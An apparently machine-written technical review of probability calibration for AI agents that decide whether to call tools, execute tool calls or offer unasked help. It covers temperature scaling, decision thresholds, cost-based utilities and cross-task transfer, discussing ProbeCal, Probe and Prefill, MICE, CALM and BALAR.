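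Adding E.S.L. to the probe's inputs had the largest effect of any option, and it made the probe worse. On geometry with the fixed toolset, the trace probe's ECE rose from 0.036 to 0.203 and its accuracy fell from 11.9% to 10.4%. Adding SORT made little difference.

### Why the temperature did not help more

Liu and colleagues say temperature scaling had a weak effect both because the probe was already fairly well calibrated and because the training questions differed from the test questions.

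The first reason is true of this probe, but a developer shouldn't assume it is true of others. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes that judged medical statements had an average ECE of 0.341 before correction, even though they were good at ranking correct statements above incorrect ones. Applying Platt scaling after training reduced the ECE to 0.135.

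The second reason is based on the uncorrected probe's ECE, which was at most 0.014 on its training data but between 0.024 and 0.094 on the test questions. Liu and colleagues call this a distribution shift, but overfitting seems at least as likely. On algebra with the fixed toolset, the training and test sets were about equally hard (18.6% and 17.7% of traces succeeded), yet the trace probe's ECE rose from 0.010 to 0.047. With CodeLlama-13B, ten times as many training questions cut the trace probe's test ECE from 0.076 to 0.034. More data of the same kind reduces overfitting, but wouldn't normally remove a difference between two kinds of question.

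A three-layer network has many parameters to fit on a few hundred questions. *Thought calibration* (2025) trained probes to decide when a model had reasoned for long enough. It used linear probes partly to avoid overfitting, but still found a large gap between training and test performance.

Either account can explain why a fitted T might fail. A fitted temperature depends on the data used to fit it, which Liu and colleagues took from the training set. For traces, scaling improved training ECE in 14 of 16 combinations but worsened test ECE in 14. For prompts, it worsened training ECE in 15 of 16 combinations but improved test ECE in all 16.

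This would happen if both probes were overconfident on new questions, and the fitted temperature was above 1 for prompts and below 1 for traces. Scaling would then have lowered the prompt probe's confidence and raised the trace probe's even further. This is a conjecture, since the tables do not list the temperatures. A cautious developer would fit T on whole questions that the probe has never seen, so that no trace from a training question influences the fit.

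### The missing inflation

Weighting the successes should have badly hurt ProbeCal's calibration. In theory, a weight of w adds ln w to every logit, and the pneumonia detector followed that rule closely. A weight equal to the ratio of failures to successes therefore shifts a confidence that matches the average success rate to 50%.

The table shows how large this effect could be with the self-built toolset, assuming one ratio for the whole training set. The fourth column gives the ECE if the probe could not distinguish between the training traces.

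| Dataset | Training success rate | Weight | ECE with no discrimination | Actual training ECE | Actual test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabMWP | 23.2% | 3.3 | 0.268 | 0.011 | 0.071 |
| Algebra | 15.4% | 5.5 | 0.346 | 0.010 | 0.049 |
| Geometry | 2.3% | about 42 | 0.477 | 0.006 | 0.019 |

The problem would remain even if the probe could partly tell traces apart. Suppose half of the TabMWP traces have a 5% chance of success and the other half 41%. A weight of 3.3 would raise these confidences to 15% and 70%, for an ECE of about 0.19. Yet the weighted probes had a training ECE of at most 0.021 across all datasets and both toolsets. Weighting raised training ECE in 28 of 32 comparisons, as theory predicts, but by no more than 0.008. It usually lowered ECE on test questions.

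Liu and colleagues do not discuss this discrepancy, so any explanation is conjecture. The probe may have nearly memorised its training traces, in which case the example weights would have had little effect, as with the tree models in the resampling experiments.

The published figures show how complete the separation would have to be. During training, each success pulls the probe's confidences up in proportion to how far its own confidence falls short of 100%. Each failure pulls them down in proportion to its confidence. Once the loss reaches its minimum, the two pulls balance. When the weight is the ratio of failures to successes, they balance only if the average shortfall among successes equals the average confidence among failures. Call this value e. If a share s of the traces succeeds, the average confidence is

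s (1 − e) + (1 − s) e = s + e (1 − 2s)

The average confidence is therefore too high by e (1 − 2s), and ECE can't be smaller than that. For TabMWP, s is 0.232 and ECE is 0.011, so e is at most 0.011 / 0.536, or about 0.02. The probe would have to give its training successes an average confidence of at least 98% and its failures at most 2%.

A network of this size might memorise the traces, since every program is different. Memorisation would also be consistent with the jump in ECE from 0.011 on training data to 0.071 on test questions. But it is a poor explanation for prompts, because the model can write both good and bad programs from the same prompt, and the prompt probe must give all of them the same confidence. If the training data included several programs per prompt, memorising could not separate them, yet the weighted prompt probe for TabMWP had a training ECE of only 0.013.

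Another possibility is that Liu and colleagues calculated a separate weighting ratio for each question instead of one for the whole training set. Their description of the method is compatible with either. Separate ratios would inflate confidence on hard questions and deflate it on easy ones, and some of these errors would cancel in the overall average. They would not cancel in ECE if the probe could distinguish the questions. For example, a question with one success in ten attempts would get a weight of 9, and one with five successes would get a weight of 1. With these weights, the best confidence would be 50% on both questions, although their success rates are 10% and 50%.

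Training may also have stopped before the example weights took full effect, or the software may have rescaled them. In the product recommendations, boosted trees produced a smaller shift than predicted, but their example weights were far larger.

The code would probably settle the question, but the paper doesn't link to any, and neither does its page on co-author Nanyun Peng's website. Until someone repeats the experiment, ProbeCal is weak evidence that class weights don't harm calibration. A developer who weights a success predictor the same way should compare its average confidence with the actual success rate on new questions.

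## Deciding whether to call a tool: temperatures, thresholds and costs

ProbeCal weighs finished traces against each other, whereas an agent deciding whether to call a tool compares a single probability with a threshold. A correction therefore changes the agent's behaviour only if it moves a probability across that threshold.

### Reading the need for a tool from activations

Sun and colleagues built a controller called Probe and Prefill on top of their probe, which predicts whether a model will fail a task without tools. They trained the probe on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 more, in 15 settings that include arithmetic, factual questions and tracing the output of code. Some of the hard tasks ask about invented people and events, which no model could know about without looking them up.

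The labels depend on the model. Without tools, Qwen3-32B solved 83% of the easy test tasks and Qwen3-1.7B only 37%, so a task labelled "tool unnecessary" for Qwen3-32B can be labelled "tool necessary" for Qwen3-1.7B.

The probe reads the activations of every layer at the last token of the prompt. For Qwen3-1.7B that is 59,392 activations per task, far more than there are training examples, so Sun's team put a strong penalty on large weights. Using all the layers gave an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.863 for the last layer alone. With only 90 training tasks, the AUROC was still 0.813.

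If the probability of needing a tool is below a threshold τ, the software starts the model's response with the sentence "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts the response with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there and is free to ignore the sentence. Raising τ therefore removes calls. (One sentence in the paper has this backwards, but its rule and its results agree.)

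The table compares the controller at τ = 0.5 with instructions in the prompt. The changes are relative to a neutral prompt and averaged over six models.

| Method | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: use tools only if necessary | −0.06 | −1.0 |
| Prompt: tools are expensive, use sparingly | −0.46 | −8.4 |
| The same prompt, with reasoning before acting | −1.00 | −19.7 |
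| Probe and Prefill | −0.48 | −1.7 |

The "use sparingly" prompt and the probe removed about the same number of calls, but the probe was better at selecting which calls to remove. On hard tasks, the prompt lowered accuracy by 11.1 points and the probe by 0.8. The reasoning row makes reasoning look worse than it was for most models, because both Llama models described calls but then almost never produced a valid one.

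The probe's average also combines very different results for individual models. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points and Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe's prediction hardly mattered. Calls fell by 34% at τ = 0.5 and by 32% at τ = 0.1, and accuracy stayed between 88% and 89% at every threshold. Apparently the added sentence changed this model's behaviour whatever it said. The evidence that the probability itself is useful comes mainly from the four Qwen models.

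For one of these models, Qwen3-4B, Sun and colleagues fed other confidence signals into the same controller. At about 0.76 calls per task, the probe gave 90.4% accuracy. Asking the model whether it could manage without tools and using the probability of "No" gave 87.1%, and using the probability that its first token would open a tool call gave 85.6%. Stated confidence also did worse than the probe, with 82.4% accuracy at 0.52 calls per task, compared with the probe's 84.8% at 0.46.

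### Temperature and threshold as one setting

Sun and colleagues divide the probe's logit z by a temperature T before comparing the probe's output with the threshold τ. They tried T = 1, 2 and 3 and used 2 by default. For Qwen3-1.7B at τ = 0.9, raising T from 1 to 2 to 3 reduced the number of calls from 1,178 to 293 to 165, and accuracy from 77.4% to 47.9% to 42.8%. At τ = 0.5, the number of calls barely changed (2,128, 2,128 and 2,139).

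Both results follow from the sigmoid function. The controller predicts that a tool is needed when

σ(z / T) > τ

The sigmoid rises with its input, so taking the logit of both sides keeps the inequality:

z / T > ln(τ / (1 − τ))

z > T × ln(τ / (1 − τ))

Multiplying a logit by T is the same as raising the odds to the power T. A threshold of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. At T = 2 the odds become 81 to 1, which is a threshold of 0.988 on the probe's original scale, and at T = 3 they become 729 to 1, or 0.9986. A threshold of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, which are the same at any T, so the difference between 2,128 and 2,139 calls at τ = 0.5 must be noise from running the model again.

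If this is right, the three temperatures should all lie on one curve once their thresholds are converted to the same scale. They do:

| Setting | Equivalent threshold at T = 1 | Calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.5, any T | 0.500 | 2,128 to 2,139 | 88.3% to 88.5% |
| τ = 0.7, T = 1 | 0.700 | 1,819 | 86.6% |
| τ = 0.7, T = 2 | 0.845 | 1,415 | 81.6% |
| τ = 0.9, T = 1 | 0.900 | 1,178 | 77.4% |
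| τ = 0.7, T = 3 | 0.927 | 1,031 | 74.0% |
| τ = 0.9, T = 2 | 0.988 | 293 | 47.9% |
| τ = 0.9, T = 3 | 0.9986 | 165 | 42.8% |

Calls and accuracy both fall steadily down the table, regardless of the temperature used for each row. Changing T only changes which points on the curve the five tested thresholds correspond to.

The effect reverses for thresholds below 0.5. At T = 2, a threshold of 0.1 is equivalent to a threshold of 0.012 at T = 1, so the controller predicts a need for tools more often. For Qwen3-4B at τ = 0.1, raising T from 1 to 3 increased the number of tool calls from 1,797 to 2,342. Sun and colleagues describe a higher temperature as making the probe more conservative about predicting that a tool is needed, but this is true only for thresholds above 0.5.

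Setting T = 2 is a policy choice about how readily the agent calls tools. Nobody fitted these temperatures to outcomes, so they aren't calibration temperatures. The paper reports the probe's AUROC and accuracy but no ECE, so a reader can't tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low at T = 1, or whether T = 2 improved or worsened their calibration.

Costs are a better way to set that policy. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a call costs c, and the agent answers correctly 95% of the time when it uses a tool. If the probability of failing without the tool is p, calling is worth 0.95 − c and not calling is worth 1 − p. The agent should call when

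p > 0.05 + c

If a call costs a tenth of what a right answer is worth, the threshold is 0.15. A threshold of 0.9 makes sense only if a call costs 0.85 of that value, and 0.988 only if it costs nearly 0.94. A developer who sets τ = 0.9 and leaves T at its default of 2 gets an effective threshold of 0.988, and so, probably without meaning to, treats a tool call as worth making only when it is almost certain to be needed. For Qwen3-1.7B, raising the effective threshold from 0.9 to 0.988 saved 885 calls and lost about 660 right answers.

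The calculation needs calibrated values of p. It also assumes one call per task and a tool that works equally well on easy and hard tasks.

### A trigger for unasked help

A proactive assistant watches what someone does on a computer and offers help without being asked. In many such systems, a language model decides whether to speak, and it has to run every few seconds even if the answer is nearly always "stay silent".

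In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the ProbeCal team) used a small graph network instead of a language model to decide when to offer help. Each event, such as opening a file or running a search, is a node linked to the files, applications and web pages involved, so two edits of the same script link to the same file node. The network outputs a probability that the user wants help. If it is at least 0.5, the network calls a language model to write the suggestion.

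The trigger takes 11 milliseconds per event on a server, compared with 40 for the fastest language model tested. It also ranks events better, with an AUROC of 0.738 compared with 0.668 for the best language-model trigger, for events where the benchmark's annotations require a suggestion.

Its probabilities were much less accurate than its ranking. To measure their accuracy, Liu and colleagues used a judge, a language model trained to imitate people's verdicts on suggestions. The judge assessed an empty suggestion at every event, and if it rejected the empty suggestion, they labelled the event as one where help was needed. They fitted a temperature to judge-labelled training events and got T ≈ 3.27.

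| Trigger output | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.703 | 0.310 | 0.336 | |
| Temperature-scaled | 0.703 | 0.259 | 0.227 | 0% |

Temperature scaling removed about a third of the calibration error but changed neither the AUROC nor any decision. The AUROC is the same because scaling left the events in the same order, and the decisions are the same because the threshold is 0.5, the only threshold at which temperature scaling can't change a decision. In one session, a person scrolling through a research report was assigned a probability of 73%, and the assistant spoke up. Later the same person closed a tab, which was assigned 27%, and the assistant stayed silent. Dividing the logits by 3.27 changes these probabilities to 58% and 42%, so the assistant still speaks up the first time and stays silent the second.

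### What the remaining error means

An ECE of 0.227 is still large, and much of it comes from the difference in base rates between training and test. Help was needed at 55% of the judged training events but only about 34% of the test events. The trigger fired at about 81% of the test events, which means it gave each of those a probability of at least 50%. Temperature scaling can't lower those probabilities below 50%, so the average over all test events is at least 40%. Because help was needed at only about 34% of them, ECE can't fall below about 0.06 at any temperature.

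With the fitted temperature, the trigger scored worse than a constant prediction. Predicting 50% for every event would give an ECE of 0.16 and a Brier score of 0.25, both lower than the scaled trigger's. Predicting 34% for every event would give an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.224. The trigger's AUROC shows that its confidence carries information that a constant doesn't, but the scale is so far off that the Brier score doesn't reflect it.

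If the training and test events differ only in how often help is needed, the missing correction is a shift from 55% to 34%, which means subtracting 0.87 from every scaled logit. The event at 58% would drop to 36%, and the assistant would not have spoken. With this correction and the same threshold, it would speak only when the uncorrected probability was about 95% or higher. The 0% in the last column of the table therefore shows only that a temperature can't change the decisions, not that they were good.

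Class weighting had already shifted these logits. The original training labels record whether the dataset proposed a suggestion, and 88% of them were positive. Liu and colleagues gave positives a weight of 0.15. In theory this lowers a probability of 88% to 52%, which is much closer to 34% but still too high.

Errors in the judge's labels are a harder problem. According to the paper that introduced the judge, it agrees with human annotators about 92% of the time. Errors at that rate matter, but not enormously: if a judge is wrong 8% of the time in both directions, a true rate of 30% appears as 33%.

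The definition of "help is needed" matters far more, and the benchmark's annotations allow several. About 24% of the test events require a suggestion. The share rises to about 49% if we count every event where silence is not an acceptable response, and to about 86% if we count every event where some suggestion would be acceptable. Under the judge's labels, it is 34%. A trigger that is perfectly calibrated under one of these definitions is badly miscalibrated under the others, and fitting a temperature to the judge's labels can only calibrate the probabilities to the judge's definition.

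The trigger was still useful, since a threshold can be chosen by its results even if the trigger's scores aren't accurate probabilities. Liu and colleagues evaluated the whole assistant by its F1 score, which combines the share of its suggestions that the judge accepted with the share of opportunities it caught. Averaged over 14 language models, F1 was 74.0 with the trigger and 70.7 when the assistant made a suggestion at every event. On the five models used to test other thresholds, F1 stayed between 70.4 and 73.1 for any threshold from 0.4 to 0.6.

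Adding a temperature later requires care because it changes the effect of an existing threshold. A threshold of 0.7 on the scaled probabilities corresponds to 0.94 on the original ones. A developer who chose 0.7 before scaling and kept it afterwards would unintentionally silence the assistant at many events.

### Confidence from intermediate layers

After a model writes a tool call, the system must decide whether to execute it. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) uses model-internal confidence estimators (MICE) to estimate the probability that the call is correct from how it develops across the model's layers.

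A language model computes its activations layer by layer, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into tokens. All the layers have the same width, so the final step that turns activations into token logits can also be applied to earlier layers. MICE does this to decode a preliminary version of the tool call from every layer. In the Llama models tested, roughly the first two thirds of the layers gave gibberish. After that, words related to the task appeared and gradually settled into the finished call. Subramani and colleagues expected a call that settled slowly to be more trustworthy than one that changed abruptly in the last few layers.

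MICE scores how similar each layer's version of the tool call is to the final one. A logistic regression or random forest classifier then combines these scores with the raw confidence, which is the product of the token probabilities in the call. The product leaves out formatting tokens that appear in every call, because they made the estimate noisier.

The dataset contains requests for 50 tools, split into 1,500 training and 750 test examples. A call counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference, so some calls that would have worked probably count as errors.

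The comparison includes two ways of recalibrating the raw confidence. One divides it into 25 bins and replaces each value with its bin's success rate in the training data. The other fits a smooth curve to the same data. Subramani and colleagues did not test temperature scaling.

### Expected tool-calling utility

Subramani and colleagues measured calibration with a version of ECE that uses a smooth curve instead of bins. Because good calibration alone doesn't make a predictor useful, they also introduced expected tool-calling utility, the average payoff of an agent that acts on its confidence estimates.

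It assigns a value to each of four outcomes: executing a correct call (tp), executing a wrong one (fp), holding back a wrong one (tn) and holding back a correct one (fn). The agent gains most on average by executing a call when its confidence is above

τ = (tn − fp) / ((tp − fn) + (tn − fp))

With tp = 1, fp = −4 and the other two set to zero, the threshold is the 80% used earlier. If holding back a correct call is also penalized, say at −0.2 because the user must do the job by hand, the threshold falls to 4 / 5.2, or 77%.

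In their experiments, tp is 1 and holding back is always worth 0. If a wrong call loses L, the utility over N tasks is

(correct calls executed − L × wrong calls executed) / N

On the ten invented tool calls from the start, with L = 1, the agent executes the five calls with 90% confidence. Four are correct and one is wrong, so the utility is (4 − 1) / 10 = 0.3. If every call has a confidence of 50%, none is above the threshold and the utility is 0, although ECE is also 0.

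The experiments use losses of 1/9 (low risk), 1 (medium risk) and 9 (high risk), which give thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The table shows calibration error and utility for raw confidence, binned recalibration and the random-forest version of MICE.

| Model | Confidence | Calibration error | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Raw | 0.184 | 0.351 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
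| | Binned | 0.041 | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| | MICE forest | 0.040 | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Raw | 0.229 | 0.240 | −0.129 | −0.579 |
| | Binned | 0.050 | 0.229 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| | MICE forest | 0.032 | 0.248 | 0.072 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Raw | 0.312 | 0.231 | −0.209 | −1.528 |
| | Binned | 0.036 | 0.229 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | MICE forest | 0.041 | 0.237 | 0.071 | 0.013 |

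Relying on raw confidence is dangerous when errors are heavily penalized. The agent must have executed wrong calls on at least 17% of the tasks, with more than 90% confidence in each, to score −1.528. At low risk, the choice of confidence estimate matters little because executing nearly every call is close to the best policy.

Recalibration stopped the losses, but an agent that never executes a call would also get a utility of 0.000. Never executing a call is the right policy if no call can be trusted at 90%, but it makes the agent useless for high-risk tasks. MICE did better with almost the same calibration error. For Llama-3-8B the errors were 0.041 and 0.040, yet MICE's utility at medium risk was three times as high. The difference comes from discrimination, since MICE could pick out some of the good calls.

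The gains at high risk are small. About 42% of Llama-3-8B's calls seem to have been correct, judging by the low-risk utility of an agent that executes every call, so an agent that knew which calls were correct would achieve a utility of 0.42. MICE reached 0.024, which is 18 points over 750 tasks, and one more wrong call would have halved it. The improvement at high risk was statistically significant for the two larger models but not for Llama-3.2-3B.

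The forest also did poorly on unfamiliar tools. When Subramani and colleagues held out one tool at a time from training and tested on that tool, the forest's high-risk utility was negative for all three models (−0.068 for Llama-3.2-3B), so the agent would have done better by refusing every call to a new tool. The logistic regression's utility was 0.000.

The internal layers seem to have added little to the logistic regression. It performed comparably with raw confidence as its only input, which makes it a form of Platt scaling. The forest needed both raw confidence and the layers, and raw confidence was still about three times as important as any other input.

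Temperature scaling could have partly corrected the raw confidence. At high risk, a large enough T lowers confidences below 0.9 and stops the losses, except where the computer has rounded a confidence to exactly 1. At medium risk the threshold is 0.5, so no temperature would change any decision, and the raw utilities of 0.015, −0.129 and −0.209 would stay the same.

### When the scale matters

Sun and colleagues counted every tool call equally, and the proactive assistant used one threshold for every event. With fixed stakes like these, a threshold tuned on past data is enough. Adding temperature scaling before tuning can't improve the decisions, because it doesn't change the ranking that the threshold divides. Tuning the threshold can also correct a shift, which a temperature can't. For example, if the proactive trigger's probabilities are all too high, a higher threshold compensates.

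An agent with a fixed budget doesn't need calibration either. If it can call tools on only 30% of its tasks, it can choose the 30% with the highest scores. This works as long as new tasks resemble the old ones. In a week of unusually hard tasks, the agent would run out of budget and many tasks would go without the tool they need.

The scale starts to matter when the cost varies from call to call. Subramani and colleagues note that the four values will often depend on a call's arguments as well as on the tool. A transfer of 5 dollars and one of 5,000 dollars use the same function but need different cut-offs.

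Suppose an agent's logits are all twice as large as they should be, so the right temperature is 2. For a gain of 1, the table shows the threshold each loss requires and the cut-off on the uncorrected confidence that produces the same decisions.

| Loss from a wrong call | Threshold for a calibrated confidence | Equivalent cut-off for the raw confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.988 |
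| 99 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

Tuning would require enough past calls at every level of loss to find each number in the last column separately. Fitting T = 2 gives all of them at once, including those for losses that have never come up.

This advantage depends on one temperature being right at every confidence level, and there is least evidence for that where a failed call would lose the most. If the loss is 99, an agent breaks even on calls that succeed 99% of the time and loses an average of 1 per call if they succeed 98% of the time. Among 100 held-out calls at that confidence, a developer would expect one failure at the 99% rate and two at the 98% rate, a difference far too small to detect.

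## Using one temperature on a different task

A fitted temperature reflects how far a model's confidence was off on the data used to fit it. On tasks where the model's confidence is off by a different amount, the same temperature corrects too much or too little. If the confidence is off in the opposite direction, it makes the error worse. A difference between training and test questions may be one reason temperature scaling did so little for ProbeCal. Experiments with ordinary question answering show the effect more clearly.

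### Four models and two sources of data

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, fitted two temperatures to each of four preference-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted one on multiple-choice exam questions like those in the test, and the other on Alpaca, a collection of 52,002 general instructions with responses. The table shows the ECE on the exam questions.

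| Model | Uncorrected ECE | T from Alpaca | ECE with that T | T from exam questions | ECE with that T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.1784 | 0.53 | 0.2513 | 2.18 | 0.0224 |
| Vicuna | 0.0581 | 0.85 | 0.0953 | 1.42 | 0.0294 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.1115 | 1.48 | 0.0608 | 1.98 | 0.0587 |
| Mistral | 0.3351 | 2.00 | 0.2735 | 6.44 | 0.0560 |

With matching data, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE of any tested method on three of the four models. On OLMo-2, label smoothing, which trains a model on softened targets, did slightly better, with an ECE of 0.0510.

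The Alpaca temperatures were too low for every model. For Llama and Vicuna they were below 1, which made these already overconfident models even more confident. Suppose Llama gives one option 80% and splits the rest evenly among the other three. The exam temperature lowers the 80% to 51%, while the Alpaca temperature raises it to 97%. Llama answered 66.8% of the questions correctly. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, the Alpaca temperature raised its average confidence from about 85% to about 92%.

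OLMo-2 and Mistral improved because their Alpaca temperatures were above 1, though too low. OLMo-2's Alpaca temperature of 1.48 worked almost as well as 1.98. But Mistral needed 6.44, and its Alpaca temperature of 2.00 left its ECE almost five times as high as 6.44 would have. Averaged over the four models, ECE was 0.171 without correction and 0.170 with the Alpaca temperatures.

Jin and colleagues suggest three reasons why temperatures transfer badly. A single number may be too restrictive, a model with fixed weights may have no temperature that suits every task, and the fit may depend on peculiarities of the labelled data. Differences in task difficulty probably matter too. The fitted T is below 1 when a model is right more often than its probabilities imply, which is more likely on predictable text than on exam questions.

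### How CALM trains a model

Jin and colleagues propose a method, CALM, that addresses each of their three reasons. It replaces the single temperature with many numbers, trains the model's weights as well, and adjusts the new numbers without labels.

Every token y in the vocabulary gets its own multiplier d_y and its own shift l_y. If the model's logit for the token is z_y, the adjusted probability is

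f(y) = e^(d_y z_y + l_y) / Σ e^(d_i z_i + l_i)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. If every multiplier is 1/T and every shift is 0, this is temperature scaling. Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so CALM adds 256,512 numbers to that model.

Training then has two levels. The lower level keeps the multipliers and shifts fixed and changes the model's weights to minimise the usual log loss on labelled examples. The upper level changes the multipliers and shifts to maximise the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out inputs. With four options, entropy (using natural logarithms) is 0.43 when one option has 90% and the others share the rest equally, and 1.39 when each has 25%.

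Maximising entropy alone would drive every prediction towards 25%, which would make the model useless. The lower level prevents this by requiring weights that still predict the labels well. But a perfectly flexible model could cancel any multipliers and shifts by changing its own logits, so its adjusted probabilities would be the same whatever values the upper level set. The upper level can therefore affect these probabilities only because training is limited.

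An exact solution would need to track how the best weights change with each multiplier and shift. That involves inverting a matrix of second derivatives with billions of rows, so CALM uses an approximation that needs only first derivatives:

1. Copy the model and train the copy for 20 steps on the labelled examples, with the multipliers and shifts fixed.
2. Subtract the copy's loss from the model's loss. The difference, called the residual, estimates how much further training could reduce the loss.
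3. Compute the gradient g_e of minus the entropy, and the gradient g_q of the residual.
4. Update the weights, multipliers and shifts together by stepping against g_e + λ g_q.

The factor λ decides how much the labels count in each step:

λ = max(0, 0.5 − (g_q · g_e) / ‖g_q‖²)

If the fraction is 0.8, raising the entropy already reduces the residual enough, so λ is 0. If it is −0.3, raising the entropy would work against the labels, and λ is 0.8.

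### What CALM gained and lost

The table compares CALM trained on Alpaca with CALM trained on exam questions. The fourth column gives the mean and standard deviation over three Alpaca training runs with different random seeds. The accuracies are for CALM trained on Alpaca.

| Model | Uncorrected ECE | CALM, Alpaca | CALM, Alpaca, three seeds | CALM, exam questions | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
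| Llama-3.1 | 0.1784 | 0.1050 | 0.110 ± 0.085 | 0.1752 | 66.80%, 64.45% |
| Vicuna | 0.0581 | 0.0380 | 0.040 ± 0.002 | 0.0376 | 44.70%, 44.95% |
| OLMo-2 | 0.1115 | 0.0878 | 0.089 ± 0.002 | 0.0862 | 59.70%, 58.95% |
| Mistral | 0.3351 | 0.0822 | 0.149 ± 0.121 | 0.2525 | 59.80%, 51.60% |

Trained on Alpaca, CALM lowered ECE for all four models and had the lowest ECE of any method on three of them. On OLMo-2, the temperature fitted on Alpaca gave a lower ECE (0.0608). Class-wise ECE checks the probability of every option instead of only the top one. In the paper's table, CALM's class-wise ECE on OLMo-2 (0.0912) is higher than that of the uncorrected model (0.0901) and temperature scaling (0.0812). This contradicts the paper's text, which lists CALM's as the best.

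The results for Llama and Mistral depend heavily on the random seed. Llama's average improvement was smaller than one standard deviation. Mistral's ECE averaged 0.149 over three seeds, compared with 0.0822 in the main run.

The correction that improved Mistral's calibration also caused about eight more wrong answers per 100 questions, whereas a temperature would have left its accuracy unchanged. Jin and colleagues traced both effects to using a separate multiplier and shift for each token. When they used a single multiplier and a single shift instead, Mistral's accuracy stayed at 59.9%, but its ECE was 0.3140, hardly better than with no correction. Llama's larger loss was on five other language tests, where its average accuracy fell from 72.8% to 67.0%.

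The comparison with temperature scaling may also favour CALM. For each model, Jin and colleagues tried up to 12 combinations of learning rates and kept the one with the lowest ECE among those that kept accuracy above 80% of its original level. The ECEs listed with the chosen settings match the final test results, so Jin and colleagues seem to have chosen the settings using the test questions. If so, they used labels from the target task to tune CALM but not to set the Alpaca temperature.

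Their evidence for the two-level design is also weak. A simpler method that adds a fixed reward for entropy to the ordinary loss did worse than CALM on all four models. They conclude that no fixed weight on entropy can match CALM, but they tried only 0.00001 and 0.000001, and weights that small can't support such a general claim. Another variant alternated between the two levels without the residual term. It gave Mistral a low ECE of 0.0923, but accuracy fell to 25.8%, about the same as guessing among four options.

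When exam questions were available for training, temperature scaling calibrated the models clearly better than CALM did, with an ECE on Llama of 0.0224 against 0.1752. Llama and Mistral were worse calibrated after CALM training on exam questions than after CALM training on Alpaca. Most of the other fine-tuning methods also ended with an ECE above 0.2 on this data, so repeated training on a small set of exam questions probably made the models overconfident again. CALM did raise accuracy in this setting by about 1 to 2.5 points.

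Fitting a temperature took less than a minute, and CALM took about two hours on one graphics processor. A developer who can label a few hundred examples of the new task would do better to fit a temperature to them.

CALM transferred modestly to questions with free-text answers. Jin and colleagues trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another, measuring confidence by how often 20 sampled answers agreed in meaning. On 300 test questions, the average calibration error over the four models fell from 0.0846 to 0.0671. This comparison did not include temperature scaling.

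### Opposite corrections for the same model

CALM's entropy objective assumes that a model is overconfident, but *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) shows that the same model can be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. The paper's agent is designed to question a user before answering. It has no external tools, but it makes a similar choice between gathering more information and giving an answer.

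BALAR calculates its confidence with Bayes' rule instead of taking it directly from token probabilities. A language model lists unknown factors that could affect the answer, such as how long a symptom has lasted, and marks possibilities as likely, neutral or unlikely. Ordinary software converts these labels into weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and uses them to update the probability of each diagnosis or suspect after each reply from the user.

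Echarghaoui and colleagues tested this probability on 140 clinical cases and 100 murder mysteries. For each case, they fitted a temperature on all the other cases in the same benchmark. The fitted temperatures were all above 1 for the five models tested on the clinical cases, and all below 1 for the three of those models also tested on the mysteries. They included 3.909 for the clinical cases and 0.465 for the mysteries. Scaling lowered ECE, NLL and the Brier score for every model on both benchmarks, but only because each benchmark had its own temperatures.

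The paper does not explain the opposite directions, but the way BALAR combines evidence may be the reason. Each factor can favour one answer over another by at most 4 to 1 (0.8 to 0.2), even if the evidence is as strong as a solid alibi, which would make the agent underconfident. BALAR also multiplies the factors together, so it can count the same evidence several times when factors overlap, which would make the agent overconfident. In the runs with Qwen2.5-32B, the agent typically added few factors on mysteries and five to eight on clinical cases, so overlap may have mattered more there.

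A hypothetical example shows what happens when a temperature fitted on one such task is used on another. The agent is 90% confident on each clinical case and right 64% of the time, and 70% confident on each mystery and right 86% of the time. For simplicity, the example counts each answer as either right or wrong.

| Temperature | Confidence on clinical cases (64% right) | Confidence on mysteries (86% right) |
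|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% |
| 3.909, fitted on clinical cases | 64% | 55% |
| 0.465, fitted on mysteries | 99% | 86% |
| 2.1, fitted on equal numbers of both | 74% | 60% |

The temperature fitted to the clinical cases is right for those cases, but it increases the error on mysteries from 16 points to 31. Fitting one temperature to the pooled data gives a T of 2.1, which still increases the error on mysteries to 26 points. A developer who checks only the pooled ECE would miss this increase, because the average error over both tasks falls from 21 points to 18.

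A wrong temperature could also change how many questions the agent asks. BALAR stops early once its top answer reaches a threshold of 90% or 70% probability, depending on the settings. Echarghaoui and colleagues scaled the probabilities only after the conversations had ended, so their results do not show this effect. If the agent had used the clinical temperature during the mysteries, it would have reached the threshold less often and asked more questions than it needed.

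Calibrating BALAR's beliefs does not necessarily calibrate its answers. BALAR passes its beliefs and the conversation to a final language-model call, whose answer may differ from the most probable one. With Qwen2.5-32B on the mysteries, the suspect with the highest probability was guilty 63% of the time, but the suspect named in the final answer was guilty only 47% of the time. A developer who attached the top suspect's calibrated probability to the final answer would therefore overstate that answer's accuracy by about 16 points on average.

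### A temperature for each type of question

Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, fit a separate temperature for each type of question. They study decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options without writing text. Such a model could choose which tool an agent uses. As in Hu's tests, the probabilities come from the logits of the answer letters.

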